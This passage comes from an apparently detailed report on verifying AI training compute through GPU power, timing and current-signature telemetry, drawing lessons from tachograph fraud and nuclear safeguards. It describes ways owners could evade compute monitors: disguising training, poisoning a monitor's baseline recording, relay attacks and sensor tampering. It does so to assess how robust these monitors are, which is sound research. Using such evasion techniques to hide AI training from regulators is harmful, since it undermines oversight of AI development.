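They describe three ways to use the measurements, each of which compares the computing that took place with the computing the owner has declared. Each also needs a separate check that the declared work is real, such as re-running random parts of it on trusted chips.

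*Counting chip-hours.* The sensors show how long each chip was active, and the regulator calculates how long the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU)

For example, 12,400 A100s running for 30 days use about 8.9 million chip-hours. Suppose the owner declares work that needs 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If the regulator assumes an MFU of 50 percent, the declared work accounts for 7.1 million chip-hours and leaves 1.8 million unexplained. But if the owner's engineers only achieved 40 percent, the same work would have taken all 8.9 million. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming an MFU that good engineers can achieve, and helping honest owners to reach it. This method only needs the sensor to distinguish a busy chip from an idle one, so a 5 percent error in power hardly matters.

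*Estimating operations from power.* The regulator adds up power over time, multiplied by the number of operations the chip performs per joule:

total operations = ∫ power × operations per joule dt

The second factor varies with the work and the chip's settings, and the weather can also affect a cluster's speed. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day during Llama 3's training. Training also often repeats calculations to save memory, so the regulator would have to limit how much repetition an owner could claim.

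To match physical signatures, the regulator checks whether the detailed pattern of power or other measurements fits the declared work. An owner might defeat this check by finding a faster way to do the declared work that produces the same pattern, and using the time saved for something else.

The owner might tamper with the sensors, and the sensors could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides approve one simple, open design and oversee its manufacture. Tamper-evident enclosures, random inspections and perhaps cameras would protect the devices after installation. To prevent leaks, inspectors would read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, as international nuclear inspectors do. They would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

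They expect that an owner could get around these sensors until researchers solve several problems, including predicting the power pattern of a given job. They also expect limited precision at best, which suits an agreement that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

### Giving the GPU a task to complete

A regulator could also test a GPU by giving it a task and timing the answer. A GPU that reports that it is idle should finish at its normal speed. If it is secretly training a model, the training and the task compete for the same circuits and memory, so the answer comes late.

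In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) built four such tasks and tested them on the H100 and the T4, a much smaller and older data-center GPU.

| Task | What the GPU does | What a late answer suggests | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Searches for an input whose hash falls below a target | Other work is using the memory or general-purpose cores | T4 |
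| Delay function | Squares large numbers in a sequence that it can't shorten by working in parallel | Other work is using the general-purpose cores | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiplies matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | Other work is using the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI | H100 |
| Memory test | Hashes 60 gigabytes of random data that should be in its own memory | Someone has moved the data out to make room | H100 |

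Each task includes a nonce, so the owner can't compute the answer in advance. Checking an answer takes little compute. For the matrix puzzle, the regulator can multiply the result by a few random vectors instead of repeating the whole calculation.

When Monfared and colleagues ran language models on the same GPU, the answers generally took longer, and larger models caused longer delays. The memory test gave the clearest result. Over 550 trials, answers took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory instead of the GPU's. A 72-billion-parameter model was too big to fit beside the test data and pushed some of it out, which also caused a visible delay.

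The first three tasks have to run continuously, so they use a lot of power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test runs at random moments, on average once a minute in the experiments, and uses almost no extra power. But it permanently occupies 60 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard H100. Few owners would accept that on a GPU they use for large models, so the test is better suited to GPUs that are supposed to be idle.

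Monfared and colleagues report no rates of false alarms or missed detections and leave the choice of thresholds to future work. They tested ordinary language models but did not test against an owner trying to cheat. Such an owner could pause the hidden training whenever a short task arrived, since the owner's machine has to start the task on the GPU.

Another GPU could also produce the answers. To limit this, Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic. The fingerprint distinguishes GPU models but not individual GPUs, so a second H100 could produce the answers for the first. They accept this because they mainly want to rule out other types of hardware, but it leaves a regulator open to the relay attack. Timing wouldn't reveal a substitute in a nearby rack, because the extra delay would be tiny compared with the 350 milliseconds that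 the memory test looks for.

The memory test makes substitution expensive. If the regulator gave every GPU different random data, a substitute with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold only one set, so the owner would need a spare GPU for each one that was secretly working. If the test were a short, occasional puzzle instead, one spare could solve it for many GPUs.

### Recognizing training from the current

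The pattern of a GPU's current can reveal what kind of work it is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of an H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen.

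Training was easiest to recognize by the optimizer update, a step that changes the model's parameters and doesn't occur in inference. During this step the GPU mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the current briefly dips.

The probe could expose false telemetry, although it can't measure the total power needed for an energy balance because it detects only changes in current faster than 34 cycles a second. If the BMC reported that the GPU was idle at 100 watts while the probe detected regular optimizer updates, the regulator would know the telemetry was false. This is also one of the few ways to catch a false utilization reading from outside the chip.

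An owner who can't reach the probe has to disguise the work itself. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises:

- splitting the optimizer update into small pieces
- slowing the training down
- mixing training steps with decoy inference
- mixing inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added parameters and so makes the update much shorter.

When trained on three of the four disguises and tested on the one left out, the classifier caught each of the first three at least 99 percent of the time, but it caught diluted LoRA only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip raised the diluted LoRA rate to at least 98 percent.

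The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary training of the whole model, so 30 days of work would take between 42 and 98 days. A regulator might be satisfied with that slowdown even if some disguised training escaped detection. LoRA also restricts what the owner can change in a model, which makes it a poor substitute for training a new model from scratch.

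All of this evidence comes from a single GPU on a card with its own power cable. GPUs in large training servers usually get their power through a shared baseboard, where a probe would be harder to attach. A meter for a whole building would avoid the problem. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the rhythm of a large training run in a data center's total power, using a method that can follow the rhythm as it drifts. It also estimates what an operator would have to spend to hide the rhythm. However, it uses simulated power data for lack of real recordings, so it is weaker evidence than the H200 measurements.

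In the approach Kimpson tested, an inspector records the current while the GPU does its permitted work, and a monitor later raises an alarm when the current looks different. The regulator therefore doesn't need examples of training. On one H200 with a small language model, the monitor detected all 188 periods of training Kimpson had hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a cluster of 12,400 GPUs would produce about 1,400 false alarms an hour, so a regulator would have to look for alarms that occurred on many GPUs at once or lasted a long time.

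The reference recording is the weak point. If it leaves out some permitted work, the monitor normally raises constant alarms, which alert the inspector to the problem. But an owner who secretly trains a model during the recording can keep the monitor from detecting hidden training later, without causing any false alarms. The monitor's alarm threshold is set from a separate part of the recording, about 28 minutes long. Adding 90 seconds of training to that part made the monitor miss every instance of one kind of hidden training, in which training and inference ran side by side. The inspector couldn't discover this by running ordinary training as a test, because the monitor still detected more than 99 percent of it. A better test would include disguised training, and the inspector would also need to control what the GPU runs during the recording.

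## What happened when other regulators relied on sensors in the owner's hands?

European Union truck regulators encrypted the link between a truck's motion sensor and its recorder, but drivers then fed the sensor false motion, so the regulators had to require a second source of motion data. Nuclear inspectors have mostly avoided this problem by using their own instruments and treating the plant operator's as a supplement.

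### Pulses from a truck's gearbox

A tachograph records a truck's speed and its driver's working hours so inspectors can check whether the driver has rested. A motion sensor in the gearbox sends electrical pulses as the drive shaft turns, and a *vehicle unit* in the cab converts the pulses into speed and distance. The EU's legal definition of the vehicle unit excludes the sensor and its cables (EUR-Lex, 2024). The truck's owner possesses all three, much as a server's owner possesses the GPU, the sideband link and the BMC.

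Older tachographs used a rotating wire cable, which tended to break if anyone jammed it. Newer ones used electrical pulses, which were far easier to interfere with. Convictions for tampering with the supply rose tenfold after the change, according to Anderson's *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* (1998), which the UK government funded. Some drivers stopped the pulses, while others fitted a blown fuse, which cut the recorder's power and gave them an excuse.

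The most advanced cheating device of the time, the *interruptor*, was an interposer. It sat in the cable, and the driver controlled it from the cab with a key fob. One press lowered the recorded speed by 10 percent, a second lowered it by 20 percent, and a third set it to zero. A fourth restored the true reading.

The best official figures come from a UK Vehicle Inspectorate survey of 1,060 convictions, which Anderson used.

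| Offence | Share of 854 driver convictions | Share of 206 operator convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural fraud, without tampering | 68% | 71% |
| Interference with the sensor, cable, seals or power | 25% | 21% |
| Tampering with the recorder | 5% | 7% |
| Interruptors and similar devices | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Only six convictions involved interruptors, but enforcement officers believed the devices were becoming widespread. They were very hard to find. If police stopped a speeding truck and couldn't find one, they had trouble getting a conviction, because a sealed and apparently accurate tachograph contradicted their radar. A regulator could have the same difficulty with a GPU, since a false reading with a valid authentication tag looks like good evidence for the owner.

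Inspectors more often discovered tampering when a chart recorded an impossible journey. Dundee and Southampton are about 800 kilometers apart, so a chart that showed only 600 kilometers for the trip had to be wrong.

In the most common procedural fraud, *ghosting*, two drivers set out from opposite ends of a route, met halfway, swapped trucks and drove home. Each put a new chart in the recorder at the halfway point and later showed inspectors only one chart for each day. This made it look as if each driver had spent every other night at the halfway point, when he had driven illegal hours every day. The sensor, cable and recorder all worked correctly, so the readings were true, but the identity attached to them was misleading, as in a relay attack on a GPU.

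### Encrypting the pulses

By the late 1990s the EU had decided to replace paper charts with digital tachographs, which went into service in May 2006. Each driver has a smartcard that stores their hours, and the sensor encrypts its pulses before sending them to the vehicle unit.

The hard part was distributing the keys, because mechanics at approved workshops had a long history of helping drivers cheat. Some took bribes to wind the wire of a sensor's seal the wrong way, so that it would loosen instead of breaking when the driver unscrewed the sensor. Anderson's *Monitoring and Metering* (2020), a textbook chapter, describes a solution that needs no central key service. A new vehicle unit accepts a key from the first sensor that sends one, then rejects all others. If the sensor fails, a mechanic with a special workshop card can erase the pairing and start again, and the vehicle unit keeps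 a permanent record of the change.

In one model, however, the code for a new pairing was the same as the code for a power cut, so an inspector couldn't tell a replaced sensor from a flat battery. A governance controller should give new pairings their own code, because the wrong GPU could be connected whenever one is replaced. Someone with a workshop card could also turn back the vehicle unit's clock and make two days of records unreadable, so the UK began checking mechanics' criminal records before issuing the cards.

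Encryption made the old interruptors useless. Their makers then sold a box that imitated a gearbox. A driver put the genuine sensor in the box, which could pass on the truck's real motion or leave some of it out, and the sensor encrypted whatever it detected. Drivers also used magnets to disturb the sensor without removing it. Both methods give the sensor a false physical input, as a modified sensing circuit does on a GPU board, and no protection on the link can detect it.

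The gearbox simulators appeared even though the UK government had foreseen tampering. In 1998 it told Parliament that it had secured a rule requiring approval tests by experts who knew the latest techniques, according to the official record (Hansard, 1998).

In 2008, the lack of known cases involving digital tachographs was only weak evidence that nobody was cheating. That year the head of compliance information at a UK freight association told Commercial Motor, a trade magazine, that she knew of no pending court case over a digital tachograph. Her association had handled 30,000 queries the year before, and she couldn't recall one about a digital unit. By the end of 2009, the European Commission was rewriting the technical rules because of attacks that its own research center had reported. A lack of known cases is also weak evidence that GPU telemetry is secure, because nobody yet has a regulatory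 reason to falsify it.

### A second source of motion

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* required the vehicle unit to compare the sensor's data with at least one independent source of motion information. If the sensor reported zero speed while the other source detected movement for more than a minute, the vehicle unit had to record a "Vehicle Motion Conflict". Sensors also had to be immune to magnets or trigger a fault record when a magnet disturbed them.

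The compulsory test detects only a truck that is moving while its sensor reports that it has stopped. If the second source can measure speed, the vehicle unit is allowed, but not required, to record a large disagreement between the two speeds. This comparison is probably optional because a cheap second sensor can detect movement more reliably than it can measure speed. A 10 percent understatement of speed, which the old interruptor made possible, could therefore go unrecorded. An energy balance on a server can also miss small falsifications.

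The regulation requires the vehicle unit to store only the longest conflict for each of the last ten days on which one occurred and the five longest of the past year. The unit also records a count of similar events on the day. None of this goes onto the driver's card, so an inspector has to get it from the vehicle unit. A governance controller could likewise store only selected gaps and disagreements, but five events would be far too few for a regulator to tell whether gaps on many GPUs coincided.

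These parts of the regulation applied from October 2012, more than six years after the first digital tachographs. Owners didn't have to replace working units, and trucks last about ten years, so the older design stayed on the road for a long time.

EU legislators added another check in 2014 with the *smart tachograph*, which became compulsory in newly registered vehicles in June 2019. It records the truck's position by satellite at the start and end of each trip and every three hours on longer ones, and its rules require the satellite receiver to be used as a check on the motion sensor. A text on EU Monitor describes a radio link that sends tachograph data to a roadside officer, who can use it to decide which trucks to stop. Satellite signals can also be falsified. *Monitoring and Metering*, discussing ankle tags for offenders, explains how someone could rebroadcast signals received elsewhere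 to give a false position. But a cheating driver now has to falsify two different physical quantities and keep them consistent.

The changeover has been slow. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) let owners keep using first-generation digital units on domestic routes until the units wore out, and gave international trucks 15 years to switch.

### What Anderson expected in 1998

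Anderson studied the digital design before anyone had installed it, and returned to the subject in 2007 and 2020.

| Expectation in 1998 | Later account in *Monitoring and Metering* |
|---|---|
| Ghosting would continue, with one old truck and one new one | By 2008 about 20 percent of vehicles had digital units, more than expected, perhaps because operators found them easier to cheat |
| Drivers would destroy their smartcards to lose a bad record | They do, and can drive for 15 days while waiting for a new one. Static electricity ruins about 1 percent of cards a year, so intent is hard to prove. |
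| Inspectors would lose the detailed traces that made them suspicious | They did. The new records show only whether the driver broke the rules. |
| Criminals would forge cards on a large scale | The main problem is genuine cards. Drivers borrow them, or get a second one in another country. |
| Much fraud would become almost impossible to detect | Officials think they notice unrealistic journeys about as often as before, but the devices are harder to find |

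Anderson's forecasts have a good record, but he is judging them himself, and nobody has collected figures that compare fraud on paper and digital tachographs. His most alarming forecast was of hundreds of extra deaths if control broke down. That hasn't clearly come true, since the 2020 chapter reports no such deaths.

The forecast about smartcards is the most useful for GPU monitoring. An owner who wants to lose some telemetry can hide deliberate damage among innocent failures if those failures are common enough. Anderson compared the digital tachograph to a burglar alarm, which an attacker can defeat just by making it seem unreliable.

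His account also casts doubt on whether side effects will deter tampering. One truck had its anti-lock brakes on the same fuse as the tachograph, so a driver who disabled the tachograph would also lose anti-lock braking. Many drivers disabled both anyway. An owner might similarly accept some overheated GPUs in return for a false power reading, even if the GPU's own power limit relied on the same reading.

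Much of the evidence that helped inspectors came from outside the truck. Italian police compare the times when a truck passes highway toll booths. British police check a sample of recorded journeys against a national network of number-plate cameras, and Dutch inspectors audit companies' fuel and delivery records. Legal penalties mattered too. Foreign drivers often ignored summonses to British courts, so in 2018 Britain let officers issue spot fines for past offences found in a truck's or driver's records. The number of fines rose almost tenfold.

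Signed data was less useful in court than its designers had hoped. The vehicle unit printed its digital signatures as strings of hexadecimal characters, which judges found hard to follow, and no approved equipment existed for checking them. Police went back to copying a company's disks and sealing the copies in evidence bags. If a regulator wants signed GPU readings to settle a dispute, both sides should agree beforehand on the method and software for verifying them.

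### Instruments in a nuclear plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and Euratom's inspectors do similar work within the EU. These checks, called nuclear safeguards, normally depend on measurements fully independent of the plant operator's, according to *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, a paper in the European Commission's research repository. It would be convenient for inspectors to use the operator's readings, since the operator already weighs and counts the material for business reasons.

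The paper describes an exception, the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), which makes a protected copy of the data from an instrument that the operator owns. Engineers attach a junction box to the instrument's signal line, as close to the sensor as they can. The box copies the data, signs and encrypts the copy, and sends it to the inspectors' computer. The operator's system still receives the original, and the box is electrically isolated from the signal line so that a fault in the box can't disturb the plant.

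The box groups bytes into packets by time and size without interpreting them. The inspectors' software decodes the packets later, so one design can serve many kinds of instrument.

A signature added at the junction box protects the data from that point on. If the operator later changes a weight in the plant's database, the inspectors' copy still has the original. But if the operator adjusts the scale or puts the wrong barcode on a container, the box signs a false value. Inspectors use physical measures to protect the steps before the box. They seal containers and equipment to show whether anyone has opened them, use cameras between visits, and can test a scale by placing a known weight on it.

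In *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, Thomas, Hymel and colleagues describe an extended trial with Euratom at Westinghouse's Springfields fuel plant in England. The plan was to copy data from a barcode scanner and a weighing scale. Sandia National Laboratories, the US laboratory that developed EDAS, gives three goals in a technical report of the same title: to show that the copies were useful, to find unforeseen problems, and to confirm that the operator could accept the arrangement. The trial ended in November 2015, and Sandia planned to follow it with improved junction boxes and a commercial version.

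None of the trial's three goals was to catch an operator trying to cheat, so the trial is evidence more about practicality than security. It came nine years after the first draft of a joint plan. Thomas and colleagues present EDAS as a complement to the inspectors' own instruments and suggest it could help inspectors explain anomalies.

A regulator could copy the idea on a GPU server. A sealed device next to the GPU could record and sign the traffic on the sideband link, leaving the owner's BMC in place. This would expose changes made in the BMC but not those made at the sensor. If the GPU and BMC used an encrypted session, the device couldn't read the traffic unless one of them shared the keys. The device would also work better on a slow two-wire bus than on PCIe.

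### Decoy servers

A 2026 criminal case shows how far people may go to deceive an inspector about which AI servers they have. Prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China. According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction and claimed to be the end user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in 2025.

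Prosecutors say the conspirators filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas for an audit by the manufacturer. The conspirators then allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the replicas and reused them for a US Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed the preparations.

One defendant, a broker, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, as The Indian Express reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder denies the charges and was due to go on trial on November 2, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The third defendant is a fugitive. Supermicro isn't a defendant and has denied knowing about the scheme.

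Nobody in the case is accused of falsifying telemetry. The replicas didn't work, so if an inspector had tried to power up a few and send their GPUs a cryptographic challenge, no answer would have come back. Targeting the labels was enough because inspectors relied on them. If inspectors had relied on signed challenges instead, the conspirators would have needed genuine GPUs to answer. They could perhaps have relayed the challenges to GPUs in another country, but the response times might have exposed the relay.

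The case also weakens the argument that an owner would struggle to install an interposer in each of 1,550 servers. People who allegedly prepared thousands of fake servers might not be put off by that number, though needing so many helpers might worry them more.

### Trucks, nuclear plants and GPU servers

| | Truck tachographs | Nuclear safeguards | GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the sensor? | The truck's owner | Usually the inspectors. With EDAS, the plant's operator. | The server's owner |
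| What is cheating worth? | Two drivers can do the work of four | Material for a nuclear weapon | A large undeclared training run, or billions of dollars in restricted hardware |
| How many devices? | About 500,000 sold a year in the late 1990s | Few enough for inspectors to install and seal | 12,400 GPUs for one large run, and millions worldwide |
| How often do inspectors check? | The EU's target in the 1990s was 1 percent of charts, which some governments ignored | Regular visits, with seals and cameras in between | No inspections yet |
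| Is there a second measurement? | Yes, in newer trucks, as well as toll and camera records | Yes, and it is normally the main one | Possible for power, but much harder for utilization |

Like a truck's tachograph, a GPU server's sensors are in the owner's hands, but the stakes are closer to those of a nuclear plant. Baker and colleagues propose that the regulator install the sensors, as in the nuclear model, but this would be hard to do everywhere given their estimate of millions of devices.

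Random inspection might work better on servers than on trucks. Suppose an owner has altered 10 percent of 1,550 servers, and an inspector examines 16 of them, or about 1 percent. The chance of examining at least one altered server is

1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup> ≈ 81 percent

One altered server casts doubt on a whole cluster, whereas an altered truck is evidence against only one driver or company among thousands. But the inspector would have to recognize the alteration, and the police who searched trucks for interruptors often couldn't recognize them. An owner who had changed only the BMC's software might also restore the original before the inspection.

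Computation leaves much less outside evidence than trucking does, which is an important limit on the comparison. A moving truck passes toll booths, cameras and customers, all of which can provide evidence that the owner can't alter. Electricity use is the closest equivalent for computation, but the energy needed for each operation varies, whereas the length of a road is the same for every truck.

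Nuclear inspectors have a different advantage because the material they measure still exists the next day. An inspector who doubts a container's recorded weight can weigh it again, but nobody can measure how much power a GPU drew last night. The regulator could ask the owner to re-run the declared work, but that wouldn't reveal work the owner never declared.

GPU regulators would also have less time to fix their mistakes. The EU could take more than a decade to correct its tachograph rules because each illegal journey added only a little to the total harm. A training run can finish in a month, and the owner keeps the model even if the regulator later discovers how the readings were falsified.

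The EU's legal response may be easier to apply to AI hardware than its technical one. *Monitoring and Metering* describes a 2009 law that prohibited the manipulation devices themselves, including any that alter data before encryption, and required governments to look for them. A law on AI hardware could likewise make it an offence to have an unapproved device on a GPU's sideband link or an unapproved change to its power sensor. Prosecutors would then only have to prove that the device or change was present, not which readings it had altered. Such a law would do little against a state that was secretly breaking a treaty, because that state would control its own prosecutors.
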